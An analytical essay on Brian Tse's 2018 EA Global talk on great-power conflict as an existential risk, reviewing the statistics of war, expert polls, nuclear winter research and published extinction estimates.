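# Brian Tse's 2018 talk on great-power conflict as an existential risk

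## The talk and its argument

A great power is a state able to project force worldwide, and great-power conflict means war between such states, or a rivalry that could turn into war. Historians and political scientists have long studied it as a problem of security and diplomacy. A smaller and more recent body of writing treats it as a source of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk at a London conference in October 2018, Brian Tse argued for taking it seriously as a source of such risk. His listeners were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. He suggested that they had given the subject too little attention.

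The talk is short. Most of its evidence comes from other people's books, polls and papers, and Tse hedged much of it. It has nonetheless lasted as an introduction. *Preventing Great Power Conflict*, an Effective Thesis profile for students looking for a research topic, bases its introduction on the talk.

### The event and the speaker

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that coordinates the movement, runs a series of conferences called EA Global. In 2018 it held one in San Francisco and one in London. The London conference ran from October 26 to 28, according to *EA Newsletter October 4, 2018* (2018). More than 600 people attended, including at least 40 speakers, and the theme was "Doing Good Globally" (*CEA update, October/November 2018*, 2018). The organisers had announced in *Save the dates for EA Global* (2018) that the content would be for people who already knew the movement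 well, which probably explains why Tse used several of its terms without defining them.

The Centre published a lightly edited transcript of the talk and the questions that followed on March 11, 2019, under Tse's name. The transcript appeared on the movement's website and its discussion board, the EA Forum, with a link to a YouTube video. Citations that date the talk to 2019 therefore refer to one Tse gave in autumn 2018.

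The transcript does not list an affiliation for Tse. The best contemporary account of him dates from ten weeks after the London event, when he spoke in Puerto Rico at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or outdo people at most kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes him in its participant biographies as a policy affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford. The conference schedule, in Gronlund's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019), lists him under the Future of Humanity Institute, which included the Center at the time, according to GovAI's annual report for 2018.

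According to the Future of Life Institute, Tse had been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and had worked at a Chinese start-up that made AI hardware. He had also advised the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, about its grants, and he was leading the effective altruism community in the Chinese-speaking world. He wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of its principles. He quoted the Charter's worry that AGI development could end in a race that leaves no time for safety precautions, in both English and Chinese, near the front of his Puerto Rico slides, *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (2019). *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, which he wrote with Todd in 2018, had urged some effective altruists to become specialists on China. He later founded Concordia AI,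 a Beijing organisation for AI safety. China and AI were already his subjects when he gave the London talk, but the talk was mostly about other things.

### The terms

Effective altruists call a problem a "cause area" when they consider it as a candidate for money and careers. They usually judge it by its scale (how much good solving it would do), its solvability (how much progress more effort would bring) and its neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it). A common formal version multiplies three quantities: the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, the percentage points solved per percent increase in resources, and the percent increase in resources from one more dollar. The product is the good done per extra dollar. Tse put no numbers into this formula, but the multiplication matters for his case because even an enormous problem scores zero if nobody can do anything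 about it.

Tse took the idea of a risk factor from public health. Smoking raises the chance of several fatal diseases, including lung cancer, and he proposed thinking of great-power conflict in the same way, as something that makes a range of catastrophes more likely. On this view, counting only the people a war kills directly would understate its danger. By catastrophe he nearly always meant extinction. Existential risk is usually defined to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well, but this came up only in the questions, when he warned that global government might increase the danger of permanent worldwide totalitarianism.

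Tse counted the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China as great powers. His two criteria, a permanent seat with a veto on the UN Security Council and formal recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, pick out the same five countries. He added that together they account for more than half of the world's military spending. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits formal recognition to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so it excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons.

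The omission of India is awkward because Tse used it in two of his examples. He cited India's nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China to show that war pushes states into risky technology. When an audience member asked about climate change, he imagined a dispute between China and India over geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and said that a conflict between them "could be quite catastrophic". Neither case is a conflict between two great powers as he had defined them. His historical evidence has a similar problem, because it covers five centuries in which the set of great powers changed many times. Germany and Japan, for example, fought the Second World War as great powers but are not among his five. His argument survives these problems, but the list is better read as naming the states he had most in mind than as defining which conflicts could pose the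 danger he described.

### The steps

Tse began with the Long Peace, the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the period since 1945, in which the great powers have fought no large war directly against each other. The psychologist Steven Pinker expects the trend to continue. Tse countered with a statistical paper, a poll of international relations experts and some theories of world politics, including the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and a ruling one tend to drift into war. He concluded only that people should be "reasonably alert". That is enough for his argument if the harm would be great, because a small chance of losing everything can matter more than a likely but smaller loss.

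The second step of Tse's argument concerns the harm that conflict could do. A war between nuclear powers might cause extinction directly, through a nuclear winter (a collapse of the climate under the smoke of burning cities) and the famine after it. Conflict might also cause extinction indirectly, if rival states hurried a dangerous technology into use. During questions, the moderator suggested that most of the danger lay outside "direct hot conflict", in what goes wrong through rivalry and escalation. Tse agreed only briefly, but the point changes his argument considerably. The figures on the Long Peace measure wars and their deaths, and two states can avoid war for decades and still race each other into a disaster. A listener who agreed with Pinker about war could therefore reject Tse's first step and still have to address much of his second. However, this broader argument makes "great-power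 conflict" a much vaguer term, harder to measure and to distinguish from ordinary international politics.

Tse offered his own framework for assessing neglectedness, which divides interventions into broad and specific. Broad interventions promote peace and cooperation in general, for example through better diplomacy. Specific ones reduce the risk from a particular weapon or technology. He divided these risks into conventional ones, which security professionals already study (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and emerging ones from new technology. He conceded that broad interventions and work on conventional risks have plenty of support. Peace movements and academic disciplines are devoted to them, governments have their own reasons to avoid war, and the United States alone budgets tens of billions of dollars for nuclear security.

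Even there, he thought some areas were neglected. He cited an Open Philanthropy Project report that found some of the biggest gaps in nuclear weapons policy outside the United States, and he observed that most research on the subject is done for governments, so national interest may influence it. He also mentioned a report on relations between the United States and China, but the transcript seems garbled at this point. It has "charter diplomacy", probably a mishearing of "Track II diplomacy", which means talks between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. It also describes think tanks as "constrained by a committed source of funding", where he must have meant the lack of one.

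Tse's strongest claim of neglect concerns emerging risks. The tobacco comparison applies here with an added step. Just as a lower tobacco tax leads to more smoking, a new technology can lead to more conflict between great powers, and so to everything that conflict makes more likely. Tse said that international relations scholars mostly pay no attention to such technologies. He may well have been right, but he gave no figures for researchers or funding to support this claim, and his case for a special contribution by effective altruists depends on it more than on any other.

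Tse called solvability "the variable that I'm most uncertain about" and his own remarks on it "pretty speculative". He discussed international dialogue, trade and arms control, and had reservations about each. Dialogue may achieve little where interests do not already align. Trade helps only while leaders expect it to continue. The recent campaigns on nuclear weapons were too new to judge. He proposed no intervention for the emerging technologies because he thought the research questions were still too complicated for anyone to say what should be done.

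Tse recommended starting with research, because nobody knew whether this very large problem could be solved, and finding out would take little effort compared with the stakes. He especially wanted what effective altruists call disentanglement research, which sorts a confused field into questions that people can answer. He thought the movement was suited to this work because many of its members feel more loyalty to humanity than to a nation and are used to ranking problems explicitly. He also expected some of the movement's existing concepts to be useful. The unilateralist's curse is that when many actors could each take a risky step alone, whether it is taken depends on the most optimistic of them. An information hazard is the harm that true information can do when it spreads. Differential technological progress is the policy of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

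Tse's call for more research is perhaps too easy to accept, since it would apply to almost any large and poorly understood danger. It also includes no criterion for when to stop researching and either act or give up. Tse ended with a slide of possible research questions, which might have made the proposal more specific, but the list is missing from the transcript.

### Cause X and the time horizon

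Near the end, Tse said that the risks from great-power conflict "really could be the Cause X". William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, uses that name for a hypothetical problem that deserves to rank among the most important but that the movement has so far overlooked. The idea invites comparison with past moral blindness, such as whole societies' failure to see anything wrong with slavery. Tse said that his candidate is different, because everyone knows that war is bad and that great powers might fight one. If it is Cause X, people have known about it and set it aside "for bad reasons".

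Tse did not list the bad reasons, but the rest of the talk suggests two: too much faith in the Long Peace, and the impression that governments and peace movements are already handling the problem. The movement had not ignored the problem completely. According to Tse, the Open Philanthropy Project and 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to effective altruists, had already said that the area could be promising. His claim is best read as a guess that a problem the movement already found interesting might belong among its top priorities.

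Asked how far ahead he was looking, Tse said the danger was "possible in the next two to three decades", which from 2018 means until about 2040 or 2050. He thought space mining and geoengineering were possible within ten to fifteen years. He paid little attention to the daily news and doubted that effective altruists should spend much time on it. The expert forecast he quoted covers twenty years and his estimate of nuclear extinction covers the whole century, so neither directly gives the risk for the next two to three decades.

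### What gets the most time

Tse's talk spends less time on AI and US-China rivalry than readers of his later work may expect. He discussed the rivalry in a passage on the Thucydides Trap and in an aside during the questions, when he offered China-US relations as an example of a friendship that new technology might upset, then withdrew it because "now it's not going that well". AI gets two short paragraphs, on the danger that competitors might compromise safety, and comes up again in a few of his answers. Geoengineering, space mining, molecular nanotechnology and gene editing together get more space. When he summed up the neglected niches at the end, he named space mining, molecular nanotechnology and gene editing, but not AI.

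One commenter on the EA Forum transcript objected to that balance at the time, accepting the core of Tse's argument but saying they would have guessed that AI and biological weapons were far more dangerous than space mining or gene editing. Ranking the technologies differently would not much weaken the argument, which depends on three larger questions. Is another war between great powers likely enough to plan for, when they have fought no large one directly since 1945? Could such a war, or the rivalry around it, end humanity, either through its own weapons or through some other danger? And can anyone reduce the risk?

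## Is another great-power war likely?

The Long Peace has now lasted 81 years. This could be because the world has changed or because of luck, and Tse's argument requires only that luck can't be ruled out.

### The case for a lasting peace

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker presents the Long Peace as part of a longer trend. Much of the argument rests on two graphs that Tse showed in London. The first plots the share of time in which great powers were at war with each other. Five hundred years ago they were almost always fighting, and the share has fallen steadily since. The second plots how deadly their wars were. Wars grew deadlier for most of the period even as they became rarer, but after 1945 they also became shorter and killed fewer people. That strengthens the argument, because a drop in frequency alone might have been only a pause before a bigger war.

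Pinker attributes the decline in war to trade, democracy and international society, all of which have grown a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, fewer than 10% of countries were democracies in 1945 and about half are now, while the value of world exports rose almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. Democracies have hardly ever fought each other, and countries that trade heavily lose more by fighting. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* reports that some scholars also credit nuclear weapons with preventing large conventional wars between the major powers. The optimistic case therefore rests on changes that ought to make war less likely, as well as on the decline in war itself.

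Not all of these causes apply to the conflicts that worry people most. Peace between democracies, for example, offers no reassurance about China or Russia. The record of peace also depends on which countries count as great powers. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, which was a great-power war if China was already a great power. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945, but it doesn't count as a great-power war because Ukraine is not a great power.

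### What seventy quiet years can show

Cirillo and Taleb (2015) give the statistical reply in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They assembled 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and asked whether the recent calm is unusual.

Their first finding is that deaths in war are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events dominate the total. A smaller and more familiar dataset, which covers 95 wars between states since 1816, shows the same pattern. According to 80,000 Hours, the median war in it killed 8,000 soldiers and the average war 334,000, and the Second World War alone accounts for about half of all the battle deaths. With data like this, we can learn very little from an average over a few quiet decades.

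Cirillo and Taleb measured the fatness of the tail with a parameter, ξ, from the standard model of extreme events. Among wars above a high threshold, the chance that one exceeds it by more than w deaths is (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale. They estimated ξ at about 1.5, and the distribution has no finite average when ξ is 1 or more. But a war cannot kill more people than exist, so the true average must be finite. They therefore transformed the data to remove the upper limit, fitted the model, and converted the result back. By their estimate, the historical average of 18 million deaths for conflicts above 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, understates the true average, which is about 37 million.

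The second finding is that very large wars over the last five centuries look like random accidents arriving at a constant rate, with long and irregular gaps. If such wars come on average once every T years, the chance of seeing none in t years is exp(−t/T). Tse told his audience that Taleb expected a war with 10 million casualties about once a century. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is exp(−0.7), or about 50%. A commenter on the transcript drew a rule of thumb from the same paper that the average gap in years is 14 times the square root of the deaths in millions. For wars with 10 million deaths, this gives an average gap of 44 years and a chance of about 21% that none occurs in 70 years.

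Neither figure quite matches the paper. Cirillo and Taleb give an average gap of 133 years using raw death counts and 52 years after adjusting for population. Tse's round figure of 100 years falls between the two and is closest to their raw figure of 93 years for wars killing 5 million. The commenter's rule is close to the adjusted figures for smaller wars but about 15% too low at 10 million deaths.

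| Average gap between wars killing 10 million or more | Chance of 70 quiet years | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 133 years (raw deaths) | 59% | 54% |
| 100 years (Tse's figure) | 50% | 44% |
| 52 years (adjusted for population) | 26% | 21% |
| 44 years (commenter's rule) | 21% | 16% |

The adjustment multiplies each death toll by the growth in world population since. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world held about 240 million. Scaled to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, that becomes roughly 390 million, well above the Second World War's 230 million on the same scale. A war of that period that killed about 330,000 people counts as a ten-million war, so many more conflicts pass that threshold and the gaps between them shrink. Pinker used adjusted figures because they track the danger to an individual. Cirillo and Taleb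 disliked the practice because it inflates the tolls of ancient wars and can make violence seem to have declined. The adjustment also makes the calm since 1945 look more unusual, which supports Pinker's case a little.

A larger problem with using this table is that Tse spoke of great-power conflict, while the dataset also includes civil wars, rebellions and killings by Stalin's and Mao's governments. For great-power wars alone, 80,000 Hours starts from a rate of about two per century over the last five hundred years, or 2% a year, which gives a 20% chance of 80 years without one. Seven scholarly counts average 1.5 per century, which would raise that chance to 30%.

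If the old rate of war had continued after 1945, eighty years of great-power peace would have had a 20% chance, so the peace is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen. Suppose someone in 1945 had given even odds to two views, that the old rate would continue and that great-power war had become impossible. The peace since then should have lowered their confidence in the first view from 50% to about 17%, which is a large shift but still leaves a one-in-six chance that nothing has changed. The second view is implausibly strong, and anyone who thinks war has become rarer but not impossible should shift less.

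In the middle of their paper, Cirillo and Taleb correctly conclude that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change in violence. Elsewhere they claim more than this supports. In the abstract they describe the results as at odds with claims of a long peace, and the version in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) includes the claim that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing". But failing to find a decline does not show that there was none. In 2012, Pinker responded to an early form of Taleb's criticism by saying that his book explained a past fall in violence and did not promise that it would last. That is a fair defence of the book, but it concedes the point Tse needed, which is about the future.

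Earlier optimists had even less evidence. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, quotes a nineteenth-century historian writing just after a new war had ended nearly forty years of peace. He thought that peace was unparalleled and that wars had been becoming rarer "for a very long period".

### Later statistics and the nuclear objection

Later work mostly supports the sceptics. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) compared 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 with a simple model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer in the statistics of war. In the model, wars start at random at a constant rate and their sizes have a heavy tail. Clauset called the agreement "truly remarkable" and saw no clear sign of a change. But he cautioned that the record contains few large wars, and that a real change in one cause of war might be hidden by an opposite change in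 another. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also concluded, in *Only the Dead*, that the peace since 1945 is consistent with the older pattern.

All these calculations assume that the same process produces past and future wars. Tse raised the objection that many people think nuclear weapons changed that process. The commenter with the rule of thumb agreed, and suspected that nuclear weapons had made wars killing 1 to 20 million people less likely but had raised the share of wars that would kill hundreds of millions or billions. If that is right, the Long Peace is real but is a poor guide to the danger Tse cared about.

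The objection weakens both sides' arguments. It undermines the use of old wars to predict new ones, but Pinker's downward trend also rests mostly on data from before nuclear weapons. The remaining argument is that great-power wars are now less frequent but would be more severe, and there are only 81 years of evidence about their frequency and none about their severity.

### The 2015 poll

Tse next cited expert opinion, using figures from the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank then run by the Reuters defence correspondent Peter Apps. In *Is the risk of nuclear war rising*, Apps (2015) explains that PS21 polled 50 national security experts over six months. They included serving and former military officials, professors of international relations, and insurance and risk specialists, so Tse's phrase "international relations experts" describes only some of them.

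PS21 (2015) announced a 6.8% chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more people than the Second World War within 20 years. Tse gave 5%, based on the same experts' answers. His figure is the median, equivalent to about 0.26% a year. A few much higher guesses raised the mean to about 8.5%, and PS21's figure is the midpoint of the median and the mean. The transcript also makes it seem that 52% of the experts expected nuclear conflict to increase over the following decade, when they expected the risk of it to increase. It correctly reports that 60% thought the risk had already risen over the previous decade.

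The 5% estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. 80,000 Hours criticizes PS21 for not disclosing who the experts were, how well they had forecast before, how much they disagreed, or the criteria for judging whether a forecast had come true. Experts in this field have also erred on the side of alarm. The research group Rethink Priorities (2019) cites a survey from the mid-2000s whose median respondent saw a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, though that was the likely outcome even if the 20% estimate was right.

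The poll's ranking of possible wars is more believable than its probability estimate. Carnegie Corporation's *Our Survey Says…* (2015) reports a separate poll that year in which 1,395 international relations scholars considered war with Russia more likely than war with China, and neither very likely. PS21's panel ranked them in the same order, with a median estimate of 20% for a clash between NATO and Russia over 20 years and 10% for one between the United States and China. Most such clashes would fall far short of the catastrophe in the headline question.

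### Three theories of rivalry

Tse cited three books on the theory of great-power conflict. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, John Mearsheimer argues that great powers always seek to dominate their region, grow rich and gain nuclear superiority, so their conflicts never end. Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations* predicts that conflict between civilisations will replace the ideological conflict of the Cold War. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* applies the Thucydides Trap to China and the United States. The trap is named after Thucydides, who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

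Tse thought that such theories "suggest a lower bound of risk", but none of them gives a number for that bound. Mearsheimer's theory explains why rivalry persists better than it explains when rivals fight, since the same ambitions have led to no large war in the decades since 1945.

Only Allison's argument is based on a count of cases. He identified 16 in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them (75%) ended in war. The sample is small, though, and the result depends on what counts as a challenge. 80,000 Hours, citing a survey of the research by the political scientist Greg Cashman, reports that most other analyses find a smaller effect. The mechanism is still plausible. Two states can strike a bargain that reflects their current strength, but if one is growing faster, it will soon want better terms and cannot credibly promise not to ask for them. The declining state may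 then prefer to fight early. However, *China conflict possible but unlikely*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 83% of the American specialists it called "thought leaders" considered a major conflict with China possible but not likely, and 1% considered it inevitable.

### The near misses

During questions, the moderator asked about non-nuclear near misses, but Tse answered with nuclear ones, recalling a paper that listed "almost 40" and that he thought the Future of Life Institute had posted. A commenter suggested *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), but it lists 60 incidents, including the actual use of nuclear weapons in 1945, and the three worked for a different institute. A likelier source is the Future of Life Institute's web timeline, *Accidental Nuclear War* (Conn, 2016), though it is not a paper. Conn drew on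 declassified American events and warned that the list was probably very incomplete.

How close the incidents came to war matters more than their exact number. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Baum and colleagues note other accounts in which Arkhipov merely calmed the captain down and the submarine was never close to firing. They declined to rate how close the incidents they studied came to war because experts disagree so widely. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

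Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote the study for Rethink Priorities, noticed that many of the false alarms ended the same way, with officers finding no other sign of an attack and standing down. This points mildly the other way, since it may mean that the checks work. In 1960, for example, an early-warning system reported Soviet missiles with 99.9% certainty, and the cause turned out to be the rising moon. In an earlier study that Rodriguez cites, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the risk of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia from such incidents at 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The top of that range is 350 times the bottom, so the near misses leave the risk very uncertain.

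### Estimates since the talk

Several people have since tried to estimate the probability of another great-power war. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, written for donors, weighs three models: the historical rate of two major wars a century, a fat-tailed model of war sizes, and a model in which the risk fell after 1945. The profile by 80,000 Hours combines base rates with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Stephen Clare wrote both, so their estimates are not independent. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests.

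| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS21, 2015 (median) | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 20 years | 5% |
| Founders Pledge | War on the scale of the Second World War or larger | 100 years | About 33% |
| 80,000 Hours | War with the US, China, Russia or India on each side and 1,000 battle deaths in a year | Before 2050 | About 30% |
| Metaculus, March 2023 | World war with over 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 20% |
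| Open Nuclear Network, experts | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2045 | 5% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | By 2045 | 1% |

The estimates differ largely because they cover different events. The 30% estimate from 80,000 Hours would include a border war between China and India that killed a thousand soldiers. It also fits poorly with Metaculus's 20% chance of a great-power war killing 10 million people. Clare expects the next great-power war to cause fewer than a million casualties. If most such wars would stay that small, the Metaculus figure implies that the chance of any great-power war is well above 30%. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong. The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to explain, because both groups answered the same question.

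Even so, every figure in the table is high enough to support Tse's modest conclusion that people should be "reasonably alert". A 1% chance of nuclear catastrophe within about twenty years would be intolerable in almost any other field of safety. But the figures do not support expecting a great-power war.

Specialists have become more pessimistic since most of these estimates were made. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 geostrategists and forecasters from 72 countries, taken in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years, with great powers fighting on several fronts. Of those who did, 43% thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, and 25% in Eastern Europe. The share expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force had risen from 50% to 70% in two years.

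The 40% is the share of respondents who answered yes, not a probability of war. If each of them put the chance at 60% and everyone else put it at 10%, the average forecast would be 30%. Not everyone accepts the picture of a rising China behind these answers, either. Most respondents expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, but Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, of the Council's own economics centre, think this is very likely wrong, since at 2025 growth rates China would not overtake the United States until 2041. Allison's argument depends on China overtaking the United States, which a slower rise would delay.

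Only 22% of respondents expected any state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon by 2036, compared with 48% a year earlier. Since 40% expected a world war, at least nearly a fifth of respondents foresee one in which nobody uses a nuclear weapon.

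## Could such a war end humanity?

Tse's direct and indirect routes to extinction need different evidence. He gave a probability only for the direct route, nuclear war, which he said had a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. He took that figure from academics at a conference in Oxford.

### The 1% estimate

The conference took place in July 2008, ten years before the talk. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median guess for extinction through nuclear war was 1%. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some may have meant zero, and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried about them than most academics.

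The respondents' median estimate of the chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people was 10%, so they seem to have thought that about one such disaster in ten would leave no survivors. Their median for extinction through wars of any kind was 4%, which suggests that they thought most of the danger came from something other than nuclear weapons. Yet their median for extinction through nanotechnological weapons alone was 5%, higher than for all wars together, which makes sense only if many of the deaths from such weapons would occur outside wars.

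Two later estimates from Tse's own movement are ten and a hundred times smaller than the one he quoted. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at 0.1% over a century in *The Precipice* (2020), and 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk at around 0.01%.

### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter could follow if burning cities produce a firestorm, because the rising heat can carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks. The soot can then block sunlight for years, cooling the ground and causing harvests to fail.

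The main scientific dispute is about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), researchers largely agree that a lot of soot there would cool the whole planet. University scientists generally expect a nuclear war to put that much there, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting their own interests. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Their defenders could raise a similar suspicion about scientists who want disarmament. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the subject in 2027.

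The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, does not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. Uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosion to the famine, and the committee found the most uncertainty in how the fires would burn and how people would respond.

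Smaller arsenals don't remove the danger. In *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, Le Page (2026) reports modelling by Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues in which a small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first proposed nuclear winter, said in the abstract of his Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that the explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. The collapse of farming and society could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". He compared the mechanism to that of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which was more extreme and wiped out about 75% of known species.

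A war could kill nearly everyone without causing extinction. If it killed 99% of 8 billion people, 80 million would still be alive, some of them on islands far from any target. Their survival would depend largely on whether they could grow food in the cold, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points to research on foods that could replace failed crops. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down the linked systems that supply food, water and power. These factors could raise or lower the death toll by billions, but it is much harder to see how they would lead to the deaths of the last few million people.

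In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Clare (2022) also lowers the estimated chance of a severe nuclear winter. Rodriguez estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause one, and Clare reduces this to perhaps 5% because the science is disputed.

### Extrapolating from past wars

Another approach is to study how large wars get, regardless of the weapons used. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that the lack of any precedent for human extinction causes deep uncertainty. Using past wars to estimate the risk requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

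In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance that war directly does serious damage to humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05% and 2%. For the low end, he adds up five sources of danger: conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons nobody has invented yet. He gives each about 0.005%, half of his direct nuclear figure, which makes 0.025% in total. The high end comes from Braumoeller's statistical model, in which any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Over fifty wars, that comes to 1.5%, which Clare thinks is too high and cuts to 1%. He then doubles both ends to allow for wars that leave survivors but change the course of history for the worse. He more or less admits that the doubling is a guess. The current version of the profile, which dates from after Joe Biden's presidency, has the same range.

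Vasco Grilo, a writer on the EA Forum, thinks such figures are far too high. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he calculated combatant deaths as a share of the world's population for each year from 1816 to 2014, then fitted about a hundred curves to the worst tenth of those years. He assumed that civilians made up half of all deaths, and his preferred estimate of the chance of extinction through war is 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about 1 in 16 trillion. A power law, the kind of curve Braumoeller used, gave 0.012% a year on the same data, about two billion times as much.

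Nearly all of that gap comes from the choice of curve. Under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to grow tenfold as one that has killed 80 million. Grilo objects that this pattern must fail at some point, since it would also allow a war with 80 billion deaths. He is right, but we still don't know at what death toll it starts to fail. In the worst year of his data, combatant deaths amounted to 0.15% of humanity. Many of his curves fitted the data almost equally well, and the annual risks they implied ran from zero to 15.7%. Grilo took the median, so the few curves that implied high risks had almost no influence on his estimate.

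In the comments on Grilo's post, Clare conceded that his earlier estimate of about 1% by 2100 was too high, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected, because a third of the data comes from before 1900, when a war across several continents with modern weapons was impossible. Grilo replied that greater power to destroy often brings greater power to deter and defend, and that his number was only a starting point that didn't yet account for today's weapons. Clauset, whose study of war statistics came up earlier, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science".

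| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom (median) | Extinction through nuclear war | 2008 to 2100 | 1% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (median) | Extinction through any war | 2008 to 2100 | 4% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe through nuclear war | 100 years | 0.1% |
| 80,000 Hours | Existential catastrophe directly through nuclear weapons | 100 years | 0.01% |
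| 80,000 Hours | War large enough to cause extinction | This century | 0.025% to 1% |
| Grilo | Extinction through war, judging by past wars alone | 100 years | About 1 in 160 billion |

Clauset's conclusion applies to the high estimates as much as to Grilo's. Past wars include only two nuclear attacks, both on a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so they provide little evidence about a nuclear exchange. The 1% chance of nuclear extinction that Tse quoted now looks too high, though nobody has shown that the risk is negligible.

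In a news article titled *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, Benton (2026) reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts put those two dangers at the top of a list of 17 threats to health. But the commission compared threats by how many years of healthy life people could lose to them, so its ranking doesn't measure the probability of extinction.

### War as a risk factor

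If war is this unlikely to cause extinction directly, Tse's case depends mainly on his claim that it could contribute indirectly. The two halves of his tobacco comparison form a loop in which conflict speeds up a dangerous technology, which then makes conflict worse.

Tse gave no arithmetic for this, but the simplest version is short:

added risk = P(war) × [P(catastrophe if war) − P(catastrophe if no war)]

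Only the difference in the brackets counts, because some catastrophes would happen even without a war. Clare's published estimates are enough for a worked example. He put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at 35%. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would invent powerful new weapons this century. If they were invented, he put the chance of their use at 5% to 30% without a great-power war and 30% to 70% with one. If they were used, he put the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.1% to 15% without a war and 0.5% to 25% with one.

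This illustration uses values inside those ranges: 60% for the invention, 15% and 50% for use, and 4% and 7% for catastrophe. Without a war, the risk is 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.04, or 0.36%. With a war, it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.07, or 2.1%, which is 1.74 percentage points higher. A 35% chance of war therefore adds about 0.6 points to the risk. The total is just under 1%, close to Clare's estimate of 1% to 2%, but more than a third of it would remain without any chance of war.

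Almost all the risk in Clare's model comes from future weapons, which he said he found difficult to imagine. If a war happened, he put the chance of a victor imposing permanent tyranny on the world at only about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a second disaster killing the survivors at about the same. He left out the effects of tension without war because he was too unsure of them to give numbers, although Tse's moderator thought they made up most of the danger. Those effects could even be good on balance, since frightened states also invest in defences.

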